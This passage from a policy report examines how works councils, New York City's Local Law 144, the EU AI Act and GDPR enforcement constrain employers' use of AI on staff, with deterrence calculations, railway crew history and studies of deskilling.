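Other unions have bargained over severance, automation limits and consent. In 2023, hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won severance of $2,000 per year of service for those who lose their jobs to technology. In 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts agreed to a six-year contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. Video game performers won rules that year on consent and disclosure for digital copies of their voices and movements, after a strike of almost eleven months.

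These unions could bargain over who writes a script or checks an article because they had gone on strike or could threaten to. A German works council may not call a strike, so it depends far more on which subjects the statute covers. Unions in either country can win little from an employer that could do without their members for months.

### Evidence on productivity and adoption

Aloisi and De Stefano cite an experiment by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in three German firms. They report that consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. An experiment is better evidence than a survey because it can separate the effect of consultation from other differences between firms that consult and firms that don't. But the firms that agreed to take part probably had fairly cooperative managers, and the finding does not show what happens when a works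 council refuses.

*Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, October 2026) reported that German companies with employee representatives on their supervisory boards had gone further in digital transformation than comparable companies without them. The foundation, which belongs to the German union confederation, paid academics at the universities of Marburg and Göttingen to do the research. They studied 252 listed German companies, 111 of them with employees on the board, and matched them with 252 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Their measure of digital transformation combined digital patents, the share of revenue from digital products, digital skills and whether the company had a chief digital officer on its board.

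The matching is careful, but the study provides little evidence about works councils and AI. It looks at seats on supervisory boards, which are different from a works council's right to block a system. It also relies on digital patents, and a company can hold many of these while using little AI in its own offices. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

Independent economists have found mixed results on whether workplaces with works councils use more technology. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes analysed a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found that those with a council had less digital technology than similar ones without. However, councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. This is probably because councils welcome machines that do heavy lifting and worry more about software that tracks how much workers lift. Filippo Belloc,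 Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found in a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces that those with employee representatives used more advanced technology, such as robots and data analytics.

Both findings are mainly correlations. Councils are more common in old, large workplaces, which differ from others in many ways that a survey does not capture. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining made a cleaner comparison using supervisory boards. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring employee seats on the boards of newly founded smaller stock corporations, while older ones had to keep them. The companies that kept the seats invested more in buildings and equipment. This weakens the claim that employee influence generally deters investment, though an employee minority on a board can be outvoted, unlike a council with a veto.

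None of these studies covers AI assistants or agents. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) acknowledges that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and workplaces are rare, although the confederation wants stronger co-determination.

### The employers' case against co-determination

German employers mainly object that the consent right applies too easily. Almost all office software records who did what and when, so a rule about devices "capable" of monitoring covers most of the software a company buys. Employers' organisations have long asked legislators to limit the right to systems that employers actually use to monitor staff.

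AI makes the problem worse because vendors keep changing their products. In the five months that the electricity supplier waited for its conciliation board, a vendor that updates its model every two months would have released at least two new versions. Any new monitoring function in them could require fresh consent, while a competitor without a council could have used every version.

The employers' proposal would also remove much of the protection. A supplier that bought its assistant to shorten calls could introduce it without consent and start using it to rank handlers a year later, when they depended on it. The council would then be negotiating over a system already in use.

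A framework agreement can reduce the delay while keeping the veto. The supplier and its council could agree in advance that a transcription tool may start after two weeks' notice, that any tool that scores individuals needs separate consent, and that updates count as new systems only if they collect new data on staff. Even Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, has published a guide to such agreements, *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026). The guide reports that 36% of companies used AI in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. This growth under the existing law is weak evidence that councils don't slow adoption, since most German companies have no council.

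The dispute has become more political. In September 2026 IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, rejected employers' proposals to restrict councils' rights, according to dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026). In December the main union and employers' confederations, the DGB and the BDA, agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of co-determination, or how much say employees should have over AI, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports. The unions do not oppose AI itself, and IG Metall's handbook for works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, calls it necessary to strengthen Germany as an industrial location.

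### What councils bargain over

Germany has no public register of works agreements, so there is no reliable count of what councils obtain on AI. Councils bargain best over matters they can take to the conciliation board, so the law gives a fair idea of their priorities. Monitoring comes first, and agreements typically limit what the software records, who may see the records, and whether managers may use them in appraisals. Training is also a realistic demand. Job security is harder to obtain because the board can order severance pay but not continued employment. A council can therefore get a promise not to dismiss anyone because of AI only through the employer's goodwill or in exchange for another concession.

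The council finds it even harder to negotiate who makes the decisions. It cannot take that question to the board on its own, but it can refuse consent on monitoring until the employer concedes on oversight. This is probably less common than agreements on data and training.

IG Metall has had to settle such questions as an employer. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, the union let its roughly 2,500 staff try out AI together in a protected setting before it negotiated binding agreements. The agreements are meant to encourage more use of AI while ruling it out for some purposes. IG Metall is not a typical employer, since it has a strong interest in showing that participation works, but trying a tool before bargaining over it could help any council that has to judge software it has never used.

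Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover the design and introduction of AI systems, because workers who hear of a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. Ernesto Klengel, who directs the Hans Böckler Foundation's labour law institute, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils are doing their best but will need standards set above firm level.

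Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* proposes that councils distinguish technology that assists employees from technology to which a firm delegates decisions. The distinction matters for the consent right. While the electricity supplier's handlers use an assistant, they produce data, and the council can stop managers from punishing them for rejecting the assistant's suggestions. Once a voice agent handles the calls alone, the supplier may no longer need the council's consent, because there are no employees on those calls to monitor.

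## Who detects a breach and what it costs the firm

The rules differ in who can see a breach, who has to prove it, what the firm loses and how soon. When a German employer introduces an AI assistant without its works council's consent, the council's members find out because they encounter it in their own work. In New York, a job applicant usually doesn't find out that a filter rejected their CV, and the city agency that could fine the employer may never hear of it.

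| Tool | Who can see a breach | Who must prove it | What the firm can lose | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, such as China's opinion No. 29 | Officials, if they ask | Nobody | Nothing directly, perhaps official goodwill | No set time |
| Procurement condition | The public buyer, through audits | The buyer | Payment or the contract | Weeks or months, if another supplier is ready |
| Chinese dismissal law | The dismissed worker | The employer must prove its reason for the dismissal | Double severance | 15 months in the Hangzhou case |
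| GDPR | Workers and applicants, if they know software was involved | The firm must be able to show that it complied | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and the use of the system | Almost two years in the latest Foodinho case |
| EU AI Act, employment systems | Staff who work with the system | The authority, using records the firm must keep | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Not before December 2027 |
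| New York City's Local Law 144 | Almost nobody outside the firm | The city | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Rarely at all |
| Works council rights | Council members at work | The council must show that its rights apply | The use of the system, and usually modest penalties | Weeks with an interim order, eight months in the first French case over AI |

The laws with the largest fines depend on people who seldom see the breach.

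### New York City's Local Law 144

In late 2021 New York's city council passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools that score, classify or rank people for hiring or promotion and that replace or substantially assist human discretion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

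The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants is in Manhattan, and its filter passes 70 of 600 men and 30 of 400 women. The selection rates are 11.7% and 7.5%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.64. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.64 and keep the filter, but a rejected woman could use the published figure as evidence if she sued.

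The employer first decides whether the law covers its hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one of them would need an audit, but outsiders cannot see how either one uses it. An employer that thinks the law does not apply does not have to file anything or justify its decision to anyone.

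In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent to applicants later.

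The other 253 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, while others may have decided that theirs did not count, posted the audit where it was hard to find on their website, or ignored the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the firm can tell whether its silence is lawful. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

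The published audit results look too good to be representative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below that line. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8. A lawyer might well advise withholding such results, because a federal discrimination case can cost far more than a city fine.

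The city hardly looked for violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The department relied on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer instead, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

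The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council in June 2025 that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had received few complaints. The department later told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the city loses three in four complaints, so it cannot conclude much from the low number it receives.

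The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has reported. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

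The department has since become much more active. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took charge in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money and staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That September the city won a record $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). The new division helped recover the money, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

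Data analysts can investigate pay cases well because every delivery and payment leaves a record. There is usually no record of how heavily a recruiter weighs a score, so the city would have to make employers keep one before it could enforce Local Law 144 in the same way.

### The AI Act's dates, supervisors and fines

The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk employment systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

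Some systems will be exempt for much longer. If a vendor lawfully sells at least one unit of a CV filter in the EU before that date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption also covers firms that use the filter. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products in the autumn of 2027, and employers have a reason to keep old ones. The exemption should matter less for software that vendors rebuild every few months, although authorities and courts will have to decide which updates are significant.

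Each EU country appoints a market surveillance authority to enforce the Act. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency, and Germany's government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy and telecoms networks. Neither has much experience of recruitment or shift planning. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority.

The Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system instead of the national authority when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office therefore supervises the electricity supplier's CV filter if the supplier buys it from the laboratory that trained the underlying model, but not if it buys a nearly identical filter from a vendor that licenses the model.

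An employer that breaks its oversight duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, and the 2026 amendments extended this to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million, down from €15 million.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Firms that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

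### Foodinho's two fines

European data protection authorities could already penalise firms for how they managed workers by algorithm before the AI Act. In 2021 the Italian authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy, €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders. Among other things, Foodinho had no procedure through which a rider could obtain human intervention, according to Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023). The Garante also ordered changes to the algorithms, which managed 19,000 riders, according to PYMNTS's *Italian Data Protection Watchdog Fines Foodinho Over Gig Algorithms*. Around the same time it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over its management of about 8,000 riders, according to IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy*.

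In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old Glovo courier, died in a collision during a delivery in Florence. The company then sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account. The Garante opened a new case on its own initiative. As part of that case, the financial police inspected the company in December 2022 and early 2023, and further checks followed in July 2023 after a tip-off about the couriers' app, according to Garante Privacy (2024).

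Outside researchers had meanwhile analysed the app's network traffic and found that it sent couriers' movements to undisclosed third parties, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. The app also tracked couriers' location when they were off duty, even when it was closed. This lasted until August 2023, the month after the last inspection, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

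On 13 November 2024, 23 months after the first inspection, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €5 million for breaches affecting more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* lists several problems, including the standardised messages the company sent to couriers whose accounts it had blocked. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the company had again broken the GDPR article that guarantees human intervention. The database ranks the penalty fourth among 213 employment cases.

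The repeat offender paid about €143 per courier, compared with €137 the first time. The €5 million fine, spread over the 40 months between the two decisions, comes to €125,000 a month, enough to pay 30 reviewers €50,000 a year each. The fine may have been close to the cost of a real review team, and it also covered many other breaches. A company that expected some chance of escaping a fine would have saved money by not hiring the team.

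Authorities in other countries could use the Italian findings against the same app but are not obliged to. EDRi asked trade unions and activists to press those authorities to read the decision. Foodinho's couriers could see that the app had blocked them, but the rest came out only through a death, a tip-off, police inspections and the work of people who knew how to intercept an app's traffic.

### The deterrence arithmetic

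Let S be what a firm saves each year by breaking a rule, p the chance in a year that someone catches it and imposes a penalty, and F the size of that penalty. A firm that considers only money gains from the breach unless

p·F > S.

If real human review costs $400,000 a year and a firm that fakes it has a 2% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million ($400,000 ÷ 0.02) for faking it to cost more, on average, than doing it.

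Few penalties reach that level. With the same figures in euros, the AI Act's €15 million fine has an expected cost of €300,000 a year, and its alternative cap of 3% of turnover exceeds €20 million only for firms with a turnover above about €667 million. The GDPR's €20 million fine would just reach the break-even point, but authorities almost never impose the maximum. A €5 million fine, as in the Foodinho case, would deter the firm only if its chance of being caught were above 8%.

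Delay weakens a penalty further. If the firm values money at 10% a year and pays two years after the breach, the $20 million has to rise to about $24 million to have the same effect. The firm also keeps saving on reviewers during the case unless the authority orders it to comply.

Local Law 144 demands less, so its penalties could deter more easily. A single violation that lasts a year costs at most $1,500 × 365, or $547,500. If an audit costs $50,000, a 9% chance of the full penalty would be enough to deter an employer from skipping it. But publishing a ratio of 0.64 may also lead to a lawsuit. If that adds a 5% chance of losing $5 million, the employer saves an expected $300,000 by not auditing or publishing, and the chance of the full penalty would have to be 55%. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the city might claim much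 larger sums.

The formula leaves out bad publicity, managers who obey the law because it is the law, and lawful ways to avoid a penalty. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes one such way, in which employers return to older hiring methods. This makes hiring less fair if the software was fairer than the recruiters.

Raising the probability of detection, p, is usually more practical than raising the fine, F. A court would probably find a $20 million fine disproportionate, since it is 50 times the firm's yearly saving. A works council can raise p a great deal.

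Suppose the electricity supplier promises that a person reviews every refund its voice agent refuses, then allows ten seconds per case. A regulator would need a complaint, an inspection and the logs to find this out, but the reviewers would know on their first morning. If they tell their works council and the chance of a penalty rises to 50%, the penalty has to exceed only $800,000 to deter the supplier.

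A court that rules for a works council can also suspend the system. A breach then loses the firm money on average when p·(F + L) > S, where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty, L is the firm's loss while the system is off, and S is the gain from the breach. Suppose a French firm has a new tool that saves €100,000 a month and gains €200,000 by launching it two months early to avoid a consultation. At a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty of €90,000, the amount CS Group risked, has an expected cost of only €45,000. A four-month suspension, about as long as the one at the trade-press company, adds a loss of €400,000 and raises the expected cost to €245,000, which is more than the firm gained.

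Nobody has measured how much councils raise p, so the 50% is only an illustration. French judges have ruled on breaches that councils noticed and fought over, but their rulings don't show how many breaches councils missed. A council can go to court only over its own rights, so for the ten-second reviews it might have to complain to a data protection authority or bargain over something else it can block. The reviewers may keep quiet if they expect the supplier to respond by automating their jobs too.

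### Ways round a rule

The easiest way for an employer to avoid the rules is to call the system advisory, by writing in its hiring policy that recruiters decide and that the score is only one input. Local Law 144 doesn't cover a score that counts for 30% of the decision when an interview counts for 40%.

Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, has a wider test. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), it covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, which probably includes an output given 30% weight. But legislators removed the right to opt out and the duty to state the main reasons for a refusal, and the law requires no bias audit. It will cover more employers but mostly require them to send notices.

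Override statistics are another proposed answer to the advisory defence. If recruiters changed none of 10,000 scores, it is hard to call the scores advice. But a low override rate alone proves little, so an inspector would also need to know how long recruiters spent on each case and whether they caught planted errors. The city's department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which would at least show what a recruiter sees on the screen.

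Firms can also avoid an audit by splitting a decision into parts. Suppose an employer buys tools from three vendors to score CVs, video interviews and online tests, and gives each score a weight of 30%, leaving 10% for the recruiter. Because the three scores have equal weight, none outweighs every other criterion, so on a literal reading none of the tools needs an audit, although software accounts for 90% of the result. The remedy is to test the whole process by comparing everyone who applied with everyone the employer interviewed, however many programs it used in between.

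The rules are harder to enforce when a firm moves the work to a contractor or another country. Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies, and New York City has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. Bills in the New York legislature would let applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, according to its scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also covers foreign deployers when people in the EU use the system's output.

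This works when a contractor in Manila scores the CV of an applicant in Lyon, but it does not help call handlers in Manila who take over the electricity supplier's calls while software scores every sentence. To protect them, the supplier would have to accept responsibility for its contractor's staff by contract, as a public buyer can demand through its audit rights, or a supply chain law would have to impose that responsibility.

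An employer can withhold a bad audit because the city keeps no central register and relies on employers to post their own results. Requiring auditors to send every report to the city would prevent this. Some employers might then avoid commissioning audits, so the city would also need a list of which employers use the tools. Vendors could supply one from their customer records, if a law covered them.

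The most powerful remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. EU discrimination law already does this in part. Once a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Under a similar rule for human oversight, an applicant would only have to show that software had scored them. The employer would then have to prove that a person made the decision, for example with records of how long the recruiter had the CV open. Amsterdam's appeal court came close to this when it ruled against Uber for failing to explain its reviewers' qualifications.

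Reversing the burden of proof would penalise a small firm whose recruiter read every CV carefully but wrote nothing down. Software can record most of a recruiter's review automatically, which should cost little if vendors build it in. But records of how long a recruiter spends on each CV are also a way to monitor staff, and in Germany the employer would need its works council's consent to keep them. Employers have to keep the logs required by the AI Act for only six months, and Foodinho's second case took almost two years.

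### Attempts to override state laws

American firms may not need to find ways around state AI rules if Congress overrides them. Under the US Constitution, a federal law can pre-empt (displace) state laws on the same subject, and Republicans have tried several times to do this for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them by order.

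The 2026 attempts to override state AI laws have offered federal rules in exchange. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

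By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, which were among dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Like the Senate bill on reporting AI layoffs, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

How a federal bill would affect state and local rules on deploying AI depends largely on its wording. The House draft concerns state laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Colorado's review rights, Illinois's notices and New York City's audits regulate how employers use AI, so they would probably remain in force under the draft, though vendors might contest any rule that lets applicants sue developers. A bill that overrode state AI laws in general could remove all three, and there is no federal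 equivalent to replace them. Employers would still have to obey ordinary discrimination law.

If an employer in Colorado thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Congress will cancel the state's law before anyone enforces it, the expected penalty already falls by a quarter. The fine needed to make spending $400,000 on real review worthwhile then rises from $20 million to almost $27 million.

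## Whether a retained job carries real authority

A firm can comply with rules that protect jobs and still leave its staff with nothing to decide. Four questions help establish whether a person who works with an AI system has any control over it: whether she can reject its output without being penalized, whether she has the time and data to judge it, whether she sometimes overrules it, and whether she could do the task without it.

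Suppose an insurer employs a doctor to confirm 60 refusals an hour, all proposed by its software. Suppose also that a pharmacist checks prescriptions with software that warns of dangerous drug combinations.

| Test | What an inspector can look at | Claims reviewer with a quota | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without penalty | Targets, appraisals, what happened to staff who disagreed | Every file she opens puts her behind | The law backs her, though her employer may press for speed |
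| Has time and data | Minutes per case, what the screen shows | One minute and the software's reason | The patient's medication record and a telephone |
| Sometimes overrules | Reversals, results on planted errors | Hardly ever | Regularly queries or refuses prescriptions |
| Could work unaided | Results on cases done without the software | Yes, at first | Yes, but more slowly and with some interactions missed |

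A quota can keep an insurer's doctor from using her authority to reverse refusals, even if nobody forbids her to disagree. If her quota is 60 files an hour and each takes five minutes to read, she can read only 12, a fifth of them. The insurer can still truthfully tell an inspector that she is free to reverse any refusal.

The pharmacist is in a stronger position mainly because the pharmacy cannot dispense a drug until she approves it. American federal rules on controlled drugs give her a "corresponding responsibility" for ensuring that a prescription is proper, so a manager who tells her to fill a doubtful one is asking her to risk her licence. Her employer can still weaken that authority with speed targets. Since 2022, California has barred chain pharmacies from setting quotas for work that requires a pharmacist's licence. Laws on AI oversight rarely mention quotas, though a quota probably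 affects a reviewer's decisions more than her job description does.

High override counts can be misleading, as can low ones. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Dismissing an alert takes one click, so a pharmacist who does it all day may not be exercising any judgement. A better measure is how often a person chooses the option that takes more effort, such as a pharmacist phoning the prescriber or a claims reviewer reversing a refusal.

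### Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railways employed firemen on diesel locomotives for about half a century, although diesels have no fire to tend. The fireman's original job was to load wood into the engine, according to *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. When diesels appeared in the late 1920s, the firemen's union negotiated to keep its members on the new locomotives, and in 1937 nearly all the large railways agreed to carry a fireman on practically every diesel.

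In 1959 the railways demanded an end to the practice of keeping firemen on freight and yard engines. A presidential commission reported in 1962 that these engines needed a fireman for safety only in rare situations. The union rejected the findings, and by July 1963 a national strike was imminent. Congress stopped it by imposing binding arbitration, which Time magazine said it had never done before in peacetime. The arbitrators let the railways abolish 90% of the firemen's posts, but not all at once. Firemen with more than ten years' service kept a job for life, those with two to ten years were entitled to a comparable job, and newer recruits got severance pay. The railways removed 18,000 firemen and paid out about $36 million, an average of some $2,000 each.

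The arbitrators also allowed a yard engine to run without a fireman only if it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine when the driver lets go, according to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). They had identified one useful thing the fireman still did, which was to be there if the driver collapsed, and required a substitute for it before he could be removed.

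In 1972 the railways and the union agreed to use the fireman's post to train drivers. New recruits then had to work as firemen and complete a training programme before they could become drivers, according to a later edition of the agreement, the United Transportation Union's *National Training Agreement* (1997). In 1985 another presidential board found that diesels could run safely without firemen and recommended eliminating about 5,000 posts by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs*. The union and the railways agreed that autumn to phase the posts out.

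The rule preserved income and, for its last 13 years, a way into a skilled trade. The four tests hardly apply to the fireman, because the engine produced no output for him to refuse.

### Two people on a freight train

The conductor, the second person on most American freight trains today, has much more to do. The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and in April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration made two the default minimum crew size.

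Small railways may run one-person trains if they first notify the agency and adopt safety measures such as an alerter, which stops the train if the driver doesn't respond. The largest railways, and any that want to start moving hazardous goods with a lone driver, must first convince the agency that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer" than a crew of two. They must then report safety data every year.

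Railways challenged the rule, but two of three Eleventh Circuit judges upheld it in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The agency had noted that some freight trains were nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human factors had risen more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. It listed eight of a conductor's safety functions that automatic train control does not perform. It also relied on testimony from a former engineer about a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

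Judge Branch dissented, writing that the agency had not tied the rise in accidents to crew size or named one accident caused by a one-person crew. In 2019 the same agency had abandoned a similar rule for lack of data. The 2013 derailment of an oil train at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, which killed 47 people and started the debate, is also weak evidence that one-person crews are less safe, because Canadian investigators could not conclude that the train's one-person crew contributed to the accident.

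She is right that one-person trains have been too few, and major accidents too rare, to measure how many accidents the second person prevents. But the agency could at least name tasks that a lone driver cannot do while staying in the cab, such as setting hand brakes along the train, whereas nobody could name such tasks for the fireman.

The 2024 rule's exemption process is its most useful feature for regulating AI. The 1937 agreement gave railways no way to prove that a fireman was unnecessary, and they spent decades fighting over the issue. The 2024 rule puts the burden of proof on the railway and produces data as one-person operations spread. A regulator could take the same approach to claims reviewers by requiring an insurer to keep them until it showed, using planted errors, that customers fared no worse without them.

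The rule is less strict about who the second person must be. BLET, the engineers' union, welcomed the ruling but still wants every train to be required to have a certified engineer and a certified conductor.

### Skill that fades while the machine works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems of operators who must monitor an automatic plant and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but skills fade without practice. The first operators manage because they once ran the plant by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Monitoring is also hard, since even motivated people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may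 require the most spending on training.

The first direct test of this with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared only examinations done *without* the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The six-point fall, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, means that one fewer patient in every 17 had an adenoma detected.

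The study by Budzyń and colleagues was not randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections to it. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

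A Norwegian trial found that doctors lost no skill after their AI software was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for the patients they saw, the last rate did not differ significantly from the first.

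The trial had no control group, it counted polyps by estimated size rather than laboratory-confirmed adenomas, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

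Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegians had given it up. A loss that disappears once doctors stop using the software would explain both results. If so, a hospital could be more confident about going back to the old method, but less confident that its doctors would catch the software's mistakes, because their judgement would be weakest while they were using it.

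Laboratory studies point more consistently to a loss of skill, though they use short tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 168 participants on reading questions. On the last three problems, which everyone answered without AI, those who had used it earlier solved 76%, compared with 89% for those who never had it, and they skipped more. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after losing it, and that people who had reasoned more for themselves improved more. People who ask for help may be weaker to begin with, so the researchers tried to account for this by estimating each person's initial ability.

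An employer cannot detect such a loss from ordinary results. In a board game study, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished with an average of 27 discs out of 64, against 22 for players without it. The advantage was no longer reliable once everyone played alone. The players who had used AI rated their success higher, and those who did best with it tended to do worse without it. A reviewer's fourth test therefore has to be an actual trial with the software off.

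Regular practice without software can have a fairly small effect on output. If a claims handler settles 90 cases a day with software and 30 without, working unaided one day in ten cuts her output over ten days from 900 cases to 840, or about 7%. Better design may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on how people used an AI assistant made them less likely to ask it for the answer. They then scored close to, but no better than, people who had worked without AI.

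### The person who takes the blame

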